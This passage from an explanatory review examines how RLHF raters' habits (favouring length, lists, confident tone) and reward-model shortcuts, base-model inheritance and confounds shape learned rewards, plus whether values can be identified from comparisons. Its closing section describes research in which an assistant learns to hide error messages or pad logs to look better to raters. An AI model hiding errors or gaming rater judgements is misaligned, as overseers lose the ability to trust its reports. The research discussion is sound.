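They measured twelve features of each text. Seven were proxies for the attributes in the survey. For example, the density of numbers and capitalised words stood in for "factual and informative". The other five, which included length, lists and headings, and refusal language, had no counterpart in the survey. They then compared each person's ratings of different answers to the same prompt, adjusting for the model and the answer's position.

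Length had the strongest association with ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with 5.56 more points on the 100-point scale. The same increase in lists and headings went with 1.93 more points, while the same increase in refusal language went with 2.14 fewer. Together, the five features that nobody had asked about explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven proxies. On average, people who rated an attribute as more important did not give more weight to its proxy.

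The proxies turned out to be poor measures, so their small effect is not good evidence that people don't know what they want. The density of numbers and names, for example, barely tracked whether participants found an answer factual, so Chen and colleagues instead averaged other participants' judgements of how well each model's answers did on each attribute. People who prioritised an attribute favoured the models that others perceived as strong on it. The average effect was 0.93 rating points, against 0.08 for the proxies, and it disappeared when the researchers matched each priority with the wrong attribute. Stated priorities therefore seem to guide ratings through general impressions of an answer, which can be mistaken.

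The taste for length also passes a more direct version of the test. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in other conversations, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more. This held even when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations. Their software found requests for more length or detail from 24% of participants and requests for less from 7%, though it missed most indirect requests. The evidence on formatting was too uncertain to show whether participants who mentioned it weighted lists differently.

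People also differed in stable ways. The average weight on length was 0.23 on the researchers' standardised scale, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants would mark longer answers down, but with around six conversations each, there is too little data to identify them. The stable differences were smaller for lists and headings.

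This evidence makes it hard to dismiss the preference for longer answers as a mere error. But participants also perceived longer answers as more factual, and Chen and colleagues had no independent check on accuracy, so the longer answers may have contained more facts or only seemed to.

### Second thoughts

Of these habits, the preference for a confident tone holds up worst on reflection, because it can rest on a false belief. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* found that assertiveness distorts people's judgements of errors. Someone who chose a confident answer because it seemed correct has a reason to withdraw that choice after learning that the answer contains a mistake.

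The evidence that raters like confidence for its own sake is weaker. Kirk and colleagues had a language model score conversations for opinionatedness, meaning commitment to clear positions instead of hedging. Opinionatedness had no detectable effect on participants' ratings once length and three other traits were held constant, and only a small effect on which model they ranked first. In the earlier PRISM data, Chen and colleagues found that cautious phrases barely affected ratings, although refusals lowered them.

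An experiment in *RLHS* (2025) tested how approval changes when people learn more. Participants consulted a chatbot, decided whether to buy something, and rated their satisfaction, then rated it again after learning how the decision would turn out. A model trained on immediate feedback got marginally higher first ratings than one trained on feedback that took later outcomes into account, but its ratings fell sharply once participants learned the outcome. Although the experiment did not isolate length, layout or tone, it shows that people's immediate ratings can favour a model they like less once they know the consequences.

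Raters are probably less likely to reject their preference for lists on reflection. They can see the whole layout when they choose, so they won't later discover something about it that they regret, unless tidy formatting made thin content look thorough. The preference for length falls in between, because raters often cannot tell when they choose whether the additional material is true.

### What raters are there to do

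These tests use the rater's own standpoint as the standard, but a developer may have hired raters for another purpose. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters.

Under the extension model, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. The designers can overrule them whenever they disagree. OpenAI's researchers took this view of InstructGPT when they wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They also treated less than 75% agreement with their own labels as a reason to reject an applicant.

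Under the evidence model, raters' judgements are evidence about something the designers do not decide. It may be a fact, such as whether a dosage is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether a word is offensive. Under the authority model, raters decide the matter as representatives of the public. Their choices count because of who they are, which is plausible only if the pool is random or representative and the designers have agreed to respect its decisions.

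The same habit can be an artifact under one model and exactly what the developer wanted to collect under another:

| Raters' role | What makes a choice an error | A taste for lists | A taste for confident tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers would have chosen differently | Error if the designers prefer prose | Error if the designers want doubts expressed |
| Evidence about facts | It points away from the truth | Error if layout makes a false answer look true | Error if tone hides a mistake |
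| Evidence about a community's views | It misrepresents the community | Real data if the raters are typical | Real data if the raters are typical |
| Authority | The pool or the procedure lacks legitimacy | Stands, if the pool is representative | Stands, unless the procedure misled the raters |

Coyne recommends dividing the rating task into separate questions and choosing the raters' role in each. Their ratings would serve as evidence about the facts on questions of accuracy, and as evidence about community standards on questions of offensiveness. On political controversies, raters would have authority. He thinks designers should mostly decide style, because it has no objectively right answer and the product is theirs, although raters may know more about what customers like. A liking for a confident tone would then be a matter of style in a greeting, but an error when the tone hides a wrong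 dosage.

This division is sensible for running a product, but it is less helpful to anyone who hopes a model will learn human values. Under the extension model, a developer that penalises long answers because its own staff prefer short ones has replaced the raters' taste with its own, rather than removed a distortion from people's values.

Existing datasets also mix the roles. Coyne points out that OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own conscience. Different raters may have taken different roles, in which case no single definition of an error fits all their choices. This also makes cleaning the data risky, because disagreement between raters may well reflect a mistake when there is a fact to find, but is part of the result when the aim is to learn what a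 population thinks.

### Whether there is a value to recover

A more radical objection is that raters' choices reflect no underlying values. Ghafouri and colleagues come close to this view when they write that often "the preference does not exist before the question". If so, a fondness for long answers cannot distort a rater's real preference, because the rater had none. The developer would also be helping to create the preferences it claims to measure.

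The best reply separates preferences between particular options from the values that inform them. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) draws this distinction for moral decisions about patients. Many participants weighted the patients' features noticeably differently from one session to the next, so their preferences over the available actions were unstable. Their values could still have been stable, since someone could waver between two patients while believing throughout that equality matters more than efficiency.

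PRISM offers some support for this reply. When Kirk and colleagues showed returning participants what they had written in 2023 about the AI behaviour they wanted, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. People's stated priorities also predicted which models they rated highly, so those statements were not empty.

The support is limited, because showing people their own words and asking whether they still agree encourages them to say yes. Ghafouri and colleagues also warn that people readily endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered. The study of moral decisions observed only people's judgements, so it assumes that steadier values underlie them without measuring how stable those values are.

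A rater's stable values often don't settle which of two answers is better. A rater who cares about accuracy still has to decide whether an accurate list is better than an accurate paragraph, and may have had no view until the two appeared on the screen. Choosing the list is then not an error, but it reveals little about the rater's values. Someone who asks about a medicine, however, wanted the right dose before seeing either answer. If a confident tone leads them to prefer the answer with the wrong dose, their choice works against what they wanted.

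## Do reward models copy raters' habits or add their own?

A reward model's bias, such as overrating lists, padding or flattery, can have four sources, and only one of them is a habit among raters.

A reward model can copy raters' habits, such as a preference for confident answers. It can also learn a confound in the sample, such as the style of a popular chatbot that happened to write the better answers. It may inherit associations from the pretrained language model it started as, and it can misjudge text unlike anything in the comparisons.

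Different evidence points to each possible source of a reward model's bias. If the model copied a habit from raters, people who judge the same pairs should lean the same way. If it learned a confound, the feature predicts choices in the training data, but people stop favouring it once a researcher varies it alone. If it inherited a leaning from the language model it started from, that leaning differs between reward models that learned from the same comparisons but started from different language models. If it fails on unfamiliar text, the features involved hardly appear in the comparisons. Few studies collect all this evidence, so several of the findings below fit more than one source.

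### From a lean in the data to a score

The argument for copying is partly mathematical. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) considers an ideal reward model, with unlimited data and enough capacity to match raters' choices, and concludes that any systematic bias in its scores comes from the feedback. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that neural networks often tolerate random errors in their labels, but standard training does not remove systematic ones. In its example, the chance of choosing one answer in a pair rises from 0.50 to 0.53, which under the Bradley–Terry model raises the difference in scores from 0 to log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. This difference is small for one pair, but it can recur across a whole class of prompts.

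Lists show a larger imbalance. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a public collection of comparisons behind many leading open reward models. When one answer was a list and the other was not, the list was the chosen answer 65.5% of the time. Suppose a reward model knew nothing else about these answers and added w points for a list. Its average loss on those pairs would be:

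loss = −0.655 × log σ(w) − 0.345 × log σ(−w)

The loss is smallest when σ(w) = 0.655, which gives:

w = log(0.655 / 0.345) ≈ 0.64

This imbalance alone would therefore teach the model to add 0.64 points for a list, more than 40% of the 1.5-point gap between the good and the vague answer about the sky. For technical jargon, where the figure was 54.4%, the same calculation gives 0.18 points. A real reward model scores the whole text, and other merits of the chosen answers may account for some of the imbalance, so these numbers are estimates from the imbalance alone, not measured weights.

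Only some of the choices that Bharadwaj and colleagues describe as human were made by people. According to *Skywork-Reward* (2024), the developers' account of the collection, 7,221 of its roughly 80,000 pairs come from HelpSteer2, which has human labels. The collection also includes four datasets generated entirely by language models. A reward model that learns from Skywork to favor lists may be copying AI judges as well as people.

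In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) studied both a preference dataset and a reward model trained on it, so the two can be compared. They counted how often six features appeared in the preferred and rejected answers of 700,000 pairs, which were judged by a mixture of labellers. They also tested the reward model on answers with and without each feature.

| Feature | Share of preferred answers | Share of rejected answers | Tests won by the answer with the feature |
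|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 2.4% | 1.7% | 95.5% |
| Lists | 15.0% | 10.8% | 68.5% |
| Links | 2.2% | 1.9% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative opening ("Sure, …") | 5.6% | 5.2% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 15.4% | 15.9% | 28.5% |
| Emojis | 0.5% | 0.6% | 15.0% |

The model favored the same direction as the data on all six features, even where the data showed almost no preference. This is partly because a reward model gives a text the same score every time. A person who slightly prefers lists picks them slightly more often, but a reward model that scores lists even slightly higher ranks the list first in every pair that is otherwise equal, whether the weight is 0.64 or 0.01. A win rate near 100% is therefore evidence of a consistent preference, though the preference may be weak.

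The model favoured bold type far more consistently than lists, although both were about 1.4 times as common in preferred answers as in rejected ones. The data therefore do not explain everything in the table.

### Changing one feature at a time

A reward model can match the data without matching people's tastes, because the answers with lists may also have been better. To separate the two, Bharadwaj and colleagues built counterfactual pairs for five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They collected 100 questions for each feature and had GPT-4o answer them. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to strengthen the feature. In one illustration of added jargon, an answer about exercise and healthy blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". GPT-4o then rewrote the strengthened version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions,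 so that any quirks GPT-4o introduces when editing would appear in both.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers in the United States and Britain judged the pairs for four of the features. Three of the researchers judged the pairs for vagueness themselves, because those questions concerned research on language technology. Bharadwaj and colleagues then scored the same pairs with four reward models, all trained on Skywork.

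Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share in which the model's choice differs from that of the human majority. A high skew is not a fault if people have it too, and a model can match people's overall rate while disagreeing with them about individual pairs. Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

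The reward models agreed with people best on structure. Both preferred the list at about the same rate, 89.5% of pairs for the models, and they disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. Most of that agreement comes from a shared general preference for lists. Two judges who each picked the list 89.5% of the time, independently and at random, would disagree on 19% of pairs. Still, people clearly prefer lists when little else changes, so this is the best candidate for a copied preference. Whether it counts as a rater artifact depends on the tests in the previous section, which it mostly passes.

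The models and people disagreed most about vagueness and jargon, with miscalibration above 50% for both. People preferred the version with jargon in 20.9% of pairs and the models in 47.5%. Judges choosing at random at those rates would disagree about 49% of the time, so the models' scores did not help predict which technical answers people would accept. Jargon also looks like a confound. In the training sample, answers with more jargon were slightly more likely to be preferred, perhaps because experts use more of it, but people mostly rejected jargon when GPT-4o added it to an answer that did not need it.

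It is harder to tell whether reward models copied their preferences for length and vagueness from raters. The models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. Many people evidently don't want extra words that add nothing, which helps in interpreting raters' apparent preference for length in ordinary data. But in the Skywork sample, length and vagueness each correlated with the chosen answer about as much as they did with people's choices on the new pairs, so the sample shows no obvious lean towards padding or vague answers that the models could have copied. The cause could be pretraining, unfamiliar text or imperfect rewriting. In the example of vagueness that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the vague version is also a string of labelled headings, so a preference for structure may explain some of its appeal.

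On sycophancy, people chose the more agreeable version about half the time and the reward models slightly less often. The three commercial language models tested as judges chose it in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs. At least for these questions, replacing the reward model with one of those judges would have added sycophancy that the people did not show.

Averaged over the five features, a feature's strength correlated −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. People mildly avoided these features, while the models moderately favoured them. The sizes of the two correlations are not strictly comparable, because people's choices are noisier than the models' fixed scores. But noise pulls a correlation towards zero without reversing its sign, so the models were adding a preference that these people did not share.

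How much the models added is uncertain. The researchers chose features they already suspected, and the people who judged the new pairs had not labelled the training data. The published agreement rate also implies that all three judges agreed on only about one in six length pairs, compared with more than half of the vagueness pairs. Some of the models' "errors" on length are therefore disagreements with a narrow majority that three other people might have overturned.

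### When the model contradicts the label

A reward model can also disagree with choices it was trained on. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied this in *SEAL* with two versions of a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant, one before and one after training on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the texts for 19 features. Two were target features, helpfulness and harmlessness, which the training was meant to instil. The other 17 were spoiler features, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which a model may learn to reward by accident.

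The researchers regressed the scores on these features, with a separate baseline for each pair, to estimate how many points each feature added. They call this estimate the feature imprint. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 before training on HH-RLHF to 2.09 afterwards, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2, while that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The earlier version therefore already rewarded eloquence, because of pretraining or its three training datasets, and the new comparisons reduced that reward.

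The trained model agreed with the human choice in 74% of the 160,800 pairs, up from 57% for the earlier version. It scored the rejected answer higher in the other 26%, made up of 18% where the earlier version had also disagreed with the human and 8% where it had agreed.

The 26% is not an error rate. Even a perfect reward model would contradict 18% of raters' choices on the pair about the sky, because raters choose the other answer that often. Many HH-RLHF pairs are also close calls. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of them. Where it did find a difference, it agreed with the rater on 86% of the pairs where both versions had done so, but on only 34% of those where neither had. Some of the disputed labels are probably rater mistakes that the model did not learn.

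The other reading is that GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model learned a similar notion of helpfulness from similar pretraining text. Revel and colleagues could not check this without access to that text. They tested the spoiler features more directly by having a language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. Agreement with the human choices fell by three points. Only positive sentiment had a significant effect. When the chosen answer lost its positive tone, the odds that the model would newly disagree with the human choice rose by 13%. This sensitivity to tone is too small to account for much of the 26%.

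### Shortcuts in the sample

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, examined how reward models handle choices that break a general rule. They trained the same small reward model on 25 overlapping samples of PRISM, and did the same for Community Alignment. Each comparison was in 20 of the samples and missing from the other five. They then calculated:

memorisation = (probability given to the rater's choice when the comparison was in training) − (the same probability when it was not)

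A value near zero means that training on the comparison made little difference to how well the model predicts the choice. A high value means that training on it improved the prediction a lot, so whatever rule the model learned from the other comparisons does not cover this one.

In PRISM, memorisation depended heavily on which of the 21 language models had written the two answers. The reward model had learned to recognise the styles of popular models and score them highly, and it memorised the cases in which an unpopular one won. Better models do write better answers on average, but authorship was still a confound because the reward model based its scores partly on which model had written the answer.

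Reward models cannot use that shortcut on Community Alignment, because a single model wrote all the answers. They still did markedly worse on unseen comparisons from people with at most a secondary education. These people had not discussed different topics or written weaker English. But almost all of them had joined in a second recruitment wave, so Verhoeven and colleagues suspect that the reward models had memorised a by-product of how the dataset was assembled.

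On new pairs of answers, the reward models generally favoured longer answers and answers that did as the user asked. They had memorised many of the exceptions in their training data, such as one-word answers and refusals that raters had preferred. A model like this can match the raters' exceptions on its training data and still apply crude rules to new pairs. In this respect it is worse than the raters, who made those exceptions themselves.

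The study can't show how the models arrive at a score. Verhoeven and colleagues trained a second model to predict these results from 84 features of the text and information about the raters, and they describe their findings as associations. Their reward model was also small, at about a billion parameters, although a scaled-down run with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

A reward model can learn a shortcut from very few examples. Zhang and colleagues took UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, and removed every pair in which either answer contained one of the formatting features. A reward model trained on the remaining 71,600 pairs preferred lists in 51% of tests, which is close to no preference. They then added pairs in which the answer with a list always won. When these made up 0.14% of the data, or about 100 pairs, the preference for lists rose to 71.5%, and at 0.7% it reached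 77.5%. Adding pairs that favoured bold type, also at 0.7% of the data, raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

The small percentages are less surprising than they look because the other 99% of the data contained no lists, so the list was preferred in every relevant pair. An ordinary dataset would also include thousands of pairs in which the list lost, which would counter that preference. The experiment is therefore a better guide to rare features than to common ones, since a few dozen careless or unrepresentative choices may be all the evidence a reward model gets about a rare feature.

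### What the base model brings

In this experiment, the reward model preferred bold answers in 57.5% of tests even with all bold type removed from its training data, a result the comparisons do not explain. It may well have inherited the preference from the version of Llama 3 it started from, which used bold in over half of its answers on a standard benchmark. But with only 200 test answers per feature, chance alone could move the result by about seven points, and 57.5% is only 7.5 points above an even split.

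The evidence for inheritance is much stronger for words that express values. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, put questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" to ten leading reward models. They scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a possible reply, rather than sampling answers. In earlier work with this method, a reward model built on Google's Gemma ranked variations of "Love" highest, and one built on Meta's Llama ranked variations of "Freedom" highest. The same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

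Psychologists distinguish agency, which concerns individual achievement, from communion, which concerns relationships with others. Llama-based reward models ranked agency words such as "success" and "skills" relatively higher, while Gemma-based models ranked communion words such as "friends" relatively higher. This difference held across 54 versions of the question. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed, as expected if the scores reflect what the words mean. Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities that the original pretrained models assign to these words, before any training on preferences.

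They then trained their own reward models from both starting points, using the same comparisons and settings. With 77,000 Skywork comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed for about a third of the training, and then held steady. With a different dataset, the Llama and Gemma versions became similar after roughly 100,000 comparisons, but reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both. A pair of models by other researchers still had a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities.

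This difference has the clearest source of any finding here, because the reward models were trained on the same comparisons and the raters therefore cannot explain it. Preference datasets presumably contain few choices between love and freedom, so training would leave the base model's associations largely unchanged. But the experiment does not show which reward model is closer to the raters' own values, and its one-word replies are very different from the answers that reward models normally score.

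A reward model can learn to favour sycophancy even without human raters. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) used Gemma to compare answers under the guidance of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. It then fitted a reward model that scores answers on a list of named behaviours, and sycophancy received a positive weight. Gemma's own training may have biased it towards agreement, or the agreeable answers may have been better in some way that the list did not cover.

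### Biases of newer reward models

Developers have known about several of these problems for years and have tried to correct them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models to see which problems remain. One was an older OpenAssistant model, and the other four were at or near the top of RewardBench 2, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better answer. Three of those four belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, for which people and AI systems curated the data together (*Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025).

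To test the effect of length, the researchers used school mathematics problems, where a solution can be made longer without becoming more or less correct. They compared a wrong solution of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171, and then with a correct one of about 477. The older model did no better than chance when the two solutions were of similar length, but it often picked the correct one when it was much longer, because it was rewarding length. Several of the newer models favored shorter solutions instead, and sometimes preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one.

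A reward model's bias against long answers cannot come from raters who prefer them. Fein and colleagues attribute it to developers overcorrecting for verbosity when they curated the training data. The correction created a new confound because short answers now won too often in the data.

Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers, and all five models scored hesitant wrong answers below plain wrong ones. When the correct answer was the hesitant one, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Raters also disfavoured hedging in LMArena votes and in HH-RLHF, so the models plausibly copied the habit from them. But the researchers did not ask people to judge the same answers, and people might not have penalised hesitation when the answer was right.

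They also tested agreement with the user, using only questions that a model had ranked correctly when the user offered no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models agreed with it in 24% to 63% of cases. The older model had the highest rate, but one of the newer ones reached 58%. These results are less reassuring than those of Bharadwaj and colleagues, who found the reward models no more sycophantic than people. But the two tests measure different things, since a rater may tolerate a flattering tone and still object to a false answer. Two Skywork models with the same size and training pipeline but different base models agreed with the user in 31% and 24% of cases, which suggests that the base model has some effect here too.

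Two further biases had received little attention in reward models. In multiple-choice questions, the scores depended on the position of the correct option. The scores also correlated with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlation averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models. That fits the finding by Verhoeven and colleagues that reward models learn to recognise who wrote an answer.

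*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) automated the search for biases, whereas the tests above each start with one that researchers already suspected. A language model read scored answers and proposed features that might raise the score. Other models rewrote answers to add or remove each feature, and the search kept refining the features that raised the reward model's score but that an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not prefer. On the Skywork reward model that led RewardBench 2 at the time, the search produced 17 candidates, ten of which held up on new questions.

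The strangest finding was that, on questions about political opinions, the reward model gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words. Raters are unlikely to have preferred this spacing, and the better answers they compared are unlikely to have used it, so the reward model probably failed because the text was unfamiliar. Bharadwaj and colleagues could not have found this with their five features, nor could anyone who studied only the comparisons.

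Invented detail is a more serious case. When users asked about events that had never happened, the reward model scored answers with made-up specifics 2.52 points higher than answers without them, while the AI judge preferred them only 15.6% of the time. The model may have copied raters who rewarded such detail because they could not check it. Alternatively, specific answers may have been more accurate in most of the training data, which would make specificity a confound that misleads only when there are no true details to give. Distinguishing these explanations would require human judgements of the same pairs, but Wang and colleagues used an AI judge to save the cost.

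The same model showed no preference for lists across a broad mix of questions, but it strongly favoured them, as many readers would, when a user asked how to do an everyday task.

High benchmark scores do not rule out any of these biases, because a reward model can raise its score using the same cues that mislead it elsewhere. *UNMASK* (2026) applied another automated search to RewardBench 2 and found shortcuts in the test. In the safety questions, apologetic refusals predicted the label perfectly wherever they occurred. In another part of the test, the rejected answers tended to be long and formatted, and in the questions on factual accuracy, Markdown headers partly predicted the label.

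## Can comparisons alone separate values from habits?

Suppose raters choose between two answers according to this rule:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(Δv + 0.5 × Δl)

Δv is how much better A is than B by the raters' own values, Δl is how much longer A is than B in hundreds of words, and σ is the sigmoid function of the Bradley–Terry model. If A is better by 0.4 and B is longer by 200 words, then Δl is −2, the sum is 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6, and raters choose A about 35% of the time.

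One explanation is that people value quality but are swayed by length. Another is that they also value length, so an answer is worth v + 0.5l to them and they choose without bias. Both explanations predict 35% for this pair and agree on every other pair. A mixed explanation, in which people value length at 0.2 per hundred words and are swayed by a further 0.3, makes the same predictions. A developer who collects ten times as many comparisons will estimate the combined score v + 0.5l more precisely, but will learn nothing about how much of the 0.5 is value and how much is bias.

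An explanation is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out. In the example, the combined score is identifiable up to a constant, and so is the difference in v between two answers of equal length, because the length term is then zero. The division between value and bias is not identifiable, although it determines what the developer should do. The reward model should ignore length if it is a bias, but doing so would take away something people want if length is a value.

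In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) prove a general version of this for a modified form of DPO in which each rater has a separate bias towards some feature, such as length. If the raters have judged enough pairs in common, their choices determine the differences between their biases but not the level they share. Say one rater's bias is 0.7 and another's is 0.3. The comparisons reveal the gap of 0.4, but they are equally consistent with biases of 0.4 and 0 and a feature that is really worth 0.3 to both raters.

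Where the developer draws the line between bias and reward can greatly change the trained model. Moving an amount c from bias into reward multiplies the policy's odds of producing an answer with the feature, relative to the same answer without it, by e^(c/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With c = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the odds rise about 148-fold. By default, Ferrara and colleagues choose the split that keeps the feature as common as it was in the starting model. They call the choice "a normative decision", and there is no special reason to think the starting model's habits are right.

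### Behaviour does not determine values

The problem does not depend on the particular formula in the length example. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives a value to each action in each situation. The planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's behaviour π if p(R) = π. In the length example, the 0.5 belongs in the planner if the person is swayed by length, and in the reward function if the person values length.

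They prove that for any behaviour π and any reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. The proof takes one line, which is to choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π. Someone who always picks the longer answer may therefore value long answers, short answers or nothing at all. More observation does not help, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

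Theorems of this kind are common in the study of learning, and they usually do little harm, because a preference for simple explanations rules out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity does not do this here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any compatible pair yields the behaviour as soon as one applies p to R, which takes very little extra code, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But a program that already generates the behaviour needs only a few more lines to produce any of these pairs:

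| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about a rater |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs the observed behaviour, whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for the observed action, 0 for any other | Wants exactly what they choose and never errs |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for the observed action, 0 for any other | Hates exactly what they choose and always errs |

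All three are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

The trick in the last row also works on a sensible pair. Reversing the reward function and adding a planner that reverses it back leaves the behaviour unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to show how the same behaviour can fit opposite values. Alice holds very strong cards and calls a very confident bet from her opponent, Bob. She may want the money and think, based on her cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. Her behaviour on other evenings would seem to show which is true only to an observer who already assumes a good deal about how people pursue what they want.

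The argument holds only if the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue for but do not prove. The sensible pair has to specify how large each of a person's errors is, for instance how much an irrelevant number changes what they will pay, and why the change is larger for chocolate than for wine. The absurd pairs contain no such information.

This is the argument's weakest step. A sensible pair can be very complex and still be the shortest description of the behaviour, if the brain does contain wants and imperfect ways of pursuing them. The absurd pairs would then contain the sensible one within their description of the behaviour, which would make them slightly longer. The argument may also prove too much. One could move all the content of physics from the laws into the initial conditions, or the reverse, yet few people conclude that simplicity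 is useless in physics.

The objection shows that simplicity might work, but gives little reason to rely on it. It depends on the brain dividing into wants and methods roughly where people would divide it, which nobody has shown. Even if the brain does, the reversed pair is longer only by a double negation, so the choice between a person's values and their exact opposite would depend on a few symbols of code. Either pair can be used to predict behaviour, but a developer who wants the reward function needs the correct division between wants and methods.

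Other measures of simplicity do no better. Armstrong and Mindermann show that when running time is counted as well as program length, the explanation that the rater wants nothing is still among the simplest, because a planner that ignores the reward runs about as fast as a program that just produces the rater's behaviour.

### What a developer has to assume

Standard training already makes an assumption about the planner. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that raters make random errors but no systematic ones, so anything systematic in their choices counts as value. In the length example, this assumption alone makes v + 0.5l the reward.

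People's errors are often systematic, and a slightly wrong assumption about them can badly distort the values inferred from their behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that very mild errors in the assumed link between behaviour and reward functions can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Even a correct link does not guarantee a unique answer. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how much ambiguity remains under each of the links that researchers most often assume.

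Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, which observation alone cannot supply. These are assumptions about which values are likely or what counts as a mistake. For example, one might assume that if a rater would stop preferring a longer answer after learning that its extra 200 words are padding, the rater does not value length for its own sake.

It is unclear how many such assumptions a learner would need. Stuart Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. In the optimistic one, a few labelled examples of biases and preferences are enough, because they let the learner use everything people have written about their own minds. Without the labels, it could predict that people write psychology papers and novels, but it would have no reason to treat their contents as true. In the pessimistic scenario,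 biases and preferences do not form separate kinds, so the learner can generalize only slightly beyond the examples. Armstrong points out that anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a judgement, is formally very close to a taste and quite unlike hindsight bias. A liking for long answers seems to be a similar case, since nothing in its form distinguishes it from a liking for chocolate.

People routinely infer each other's values, mostly with success, so the inference is possible. But the theorem applies to people too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong suggests that much of this is empathy, in which we project our own preferences and beliefs onto others. A learner that already had the right concepts might also be able to infer values, but it would not have got those concepts from the comparisons.

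The reply is also weakest for the cases that matter here. People readily agree that someone who drops a glass did not want to break it, but they agree much less about whether an odd choice is a taste or a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study they cite, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Shared intuition is therefore unlikely to settle whether a liking for length is an error, since researchers themselves disagree about it.

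### What raters cannot see

Another possible explanation of the 35% is that raters care only about quality, including accuracy, but can't check accuracy and so take length as a sign of it. If 100 extra words raise their estimate of an answer's worth by 0.5, they will choose exactly as in the other explanations.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses raters who see only part of what an AI system did. If raters see everything and choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, their choices determine the value of every outcome up to a constant. Raters who see only part judge by what they expect to be true given what they saw, and standard training rewards whatever looks best to them.

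In one example from Lang and colleagues, an AI assistant installs software and can suppress error messages, while the rater sees only a log. A clean log could mean that the assistant skipped a difficult step, or that it tried, failed and hid the error. If the rater is not suspicious enough, training teaches the assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the rater overestimates the policy's result more than they would overestimate the best policy's, and the policy scores higher because of it.

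Too much suspicion from raters causes the opposite fault. In another example, a successful installation prints no message by default, and a sceptical rater assumes that nothing happened. The assistant then learns to print long logs that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues use the term overjustification for a policy that gives up real value to avoid being underestimated, and compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting proving that last week's work got done. A chatbot that pads its answers to look thorough may be doing much the same. Lang and colleagues prove that if what happened fully determines what raters observe, a policy that seems best to the raters but isn't must show at least one of these faults.

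A developer who knew exactly what raters believe about things they cannot see could correct for some of the effect of those beliefs on their choices, but not always all of it. Suppose a log shows success, and the rater thinks it equally likely that the assistant had error messages switched on or off. The rater's choices reveal only the average value of the two cases. If that average is 5, the rater might value both cases at 5, or value messages on at 9 and off at 1, or the reverse. In the reverse case the rater wants errors hidden, and further comparisons between logs cannot rule this out.

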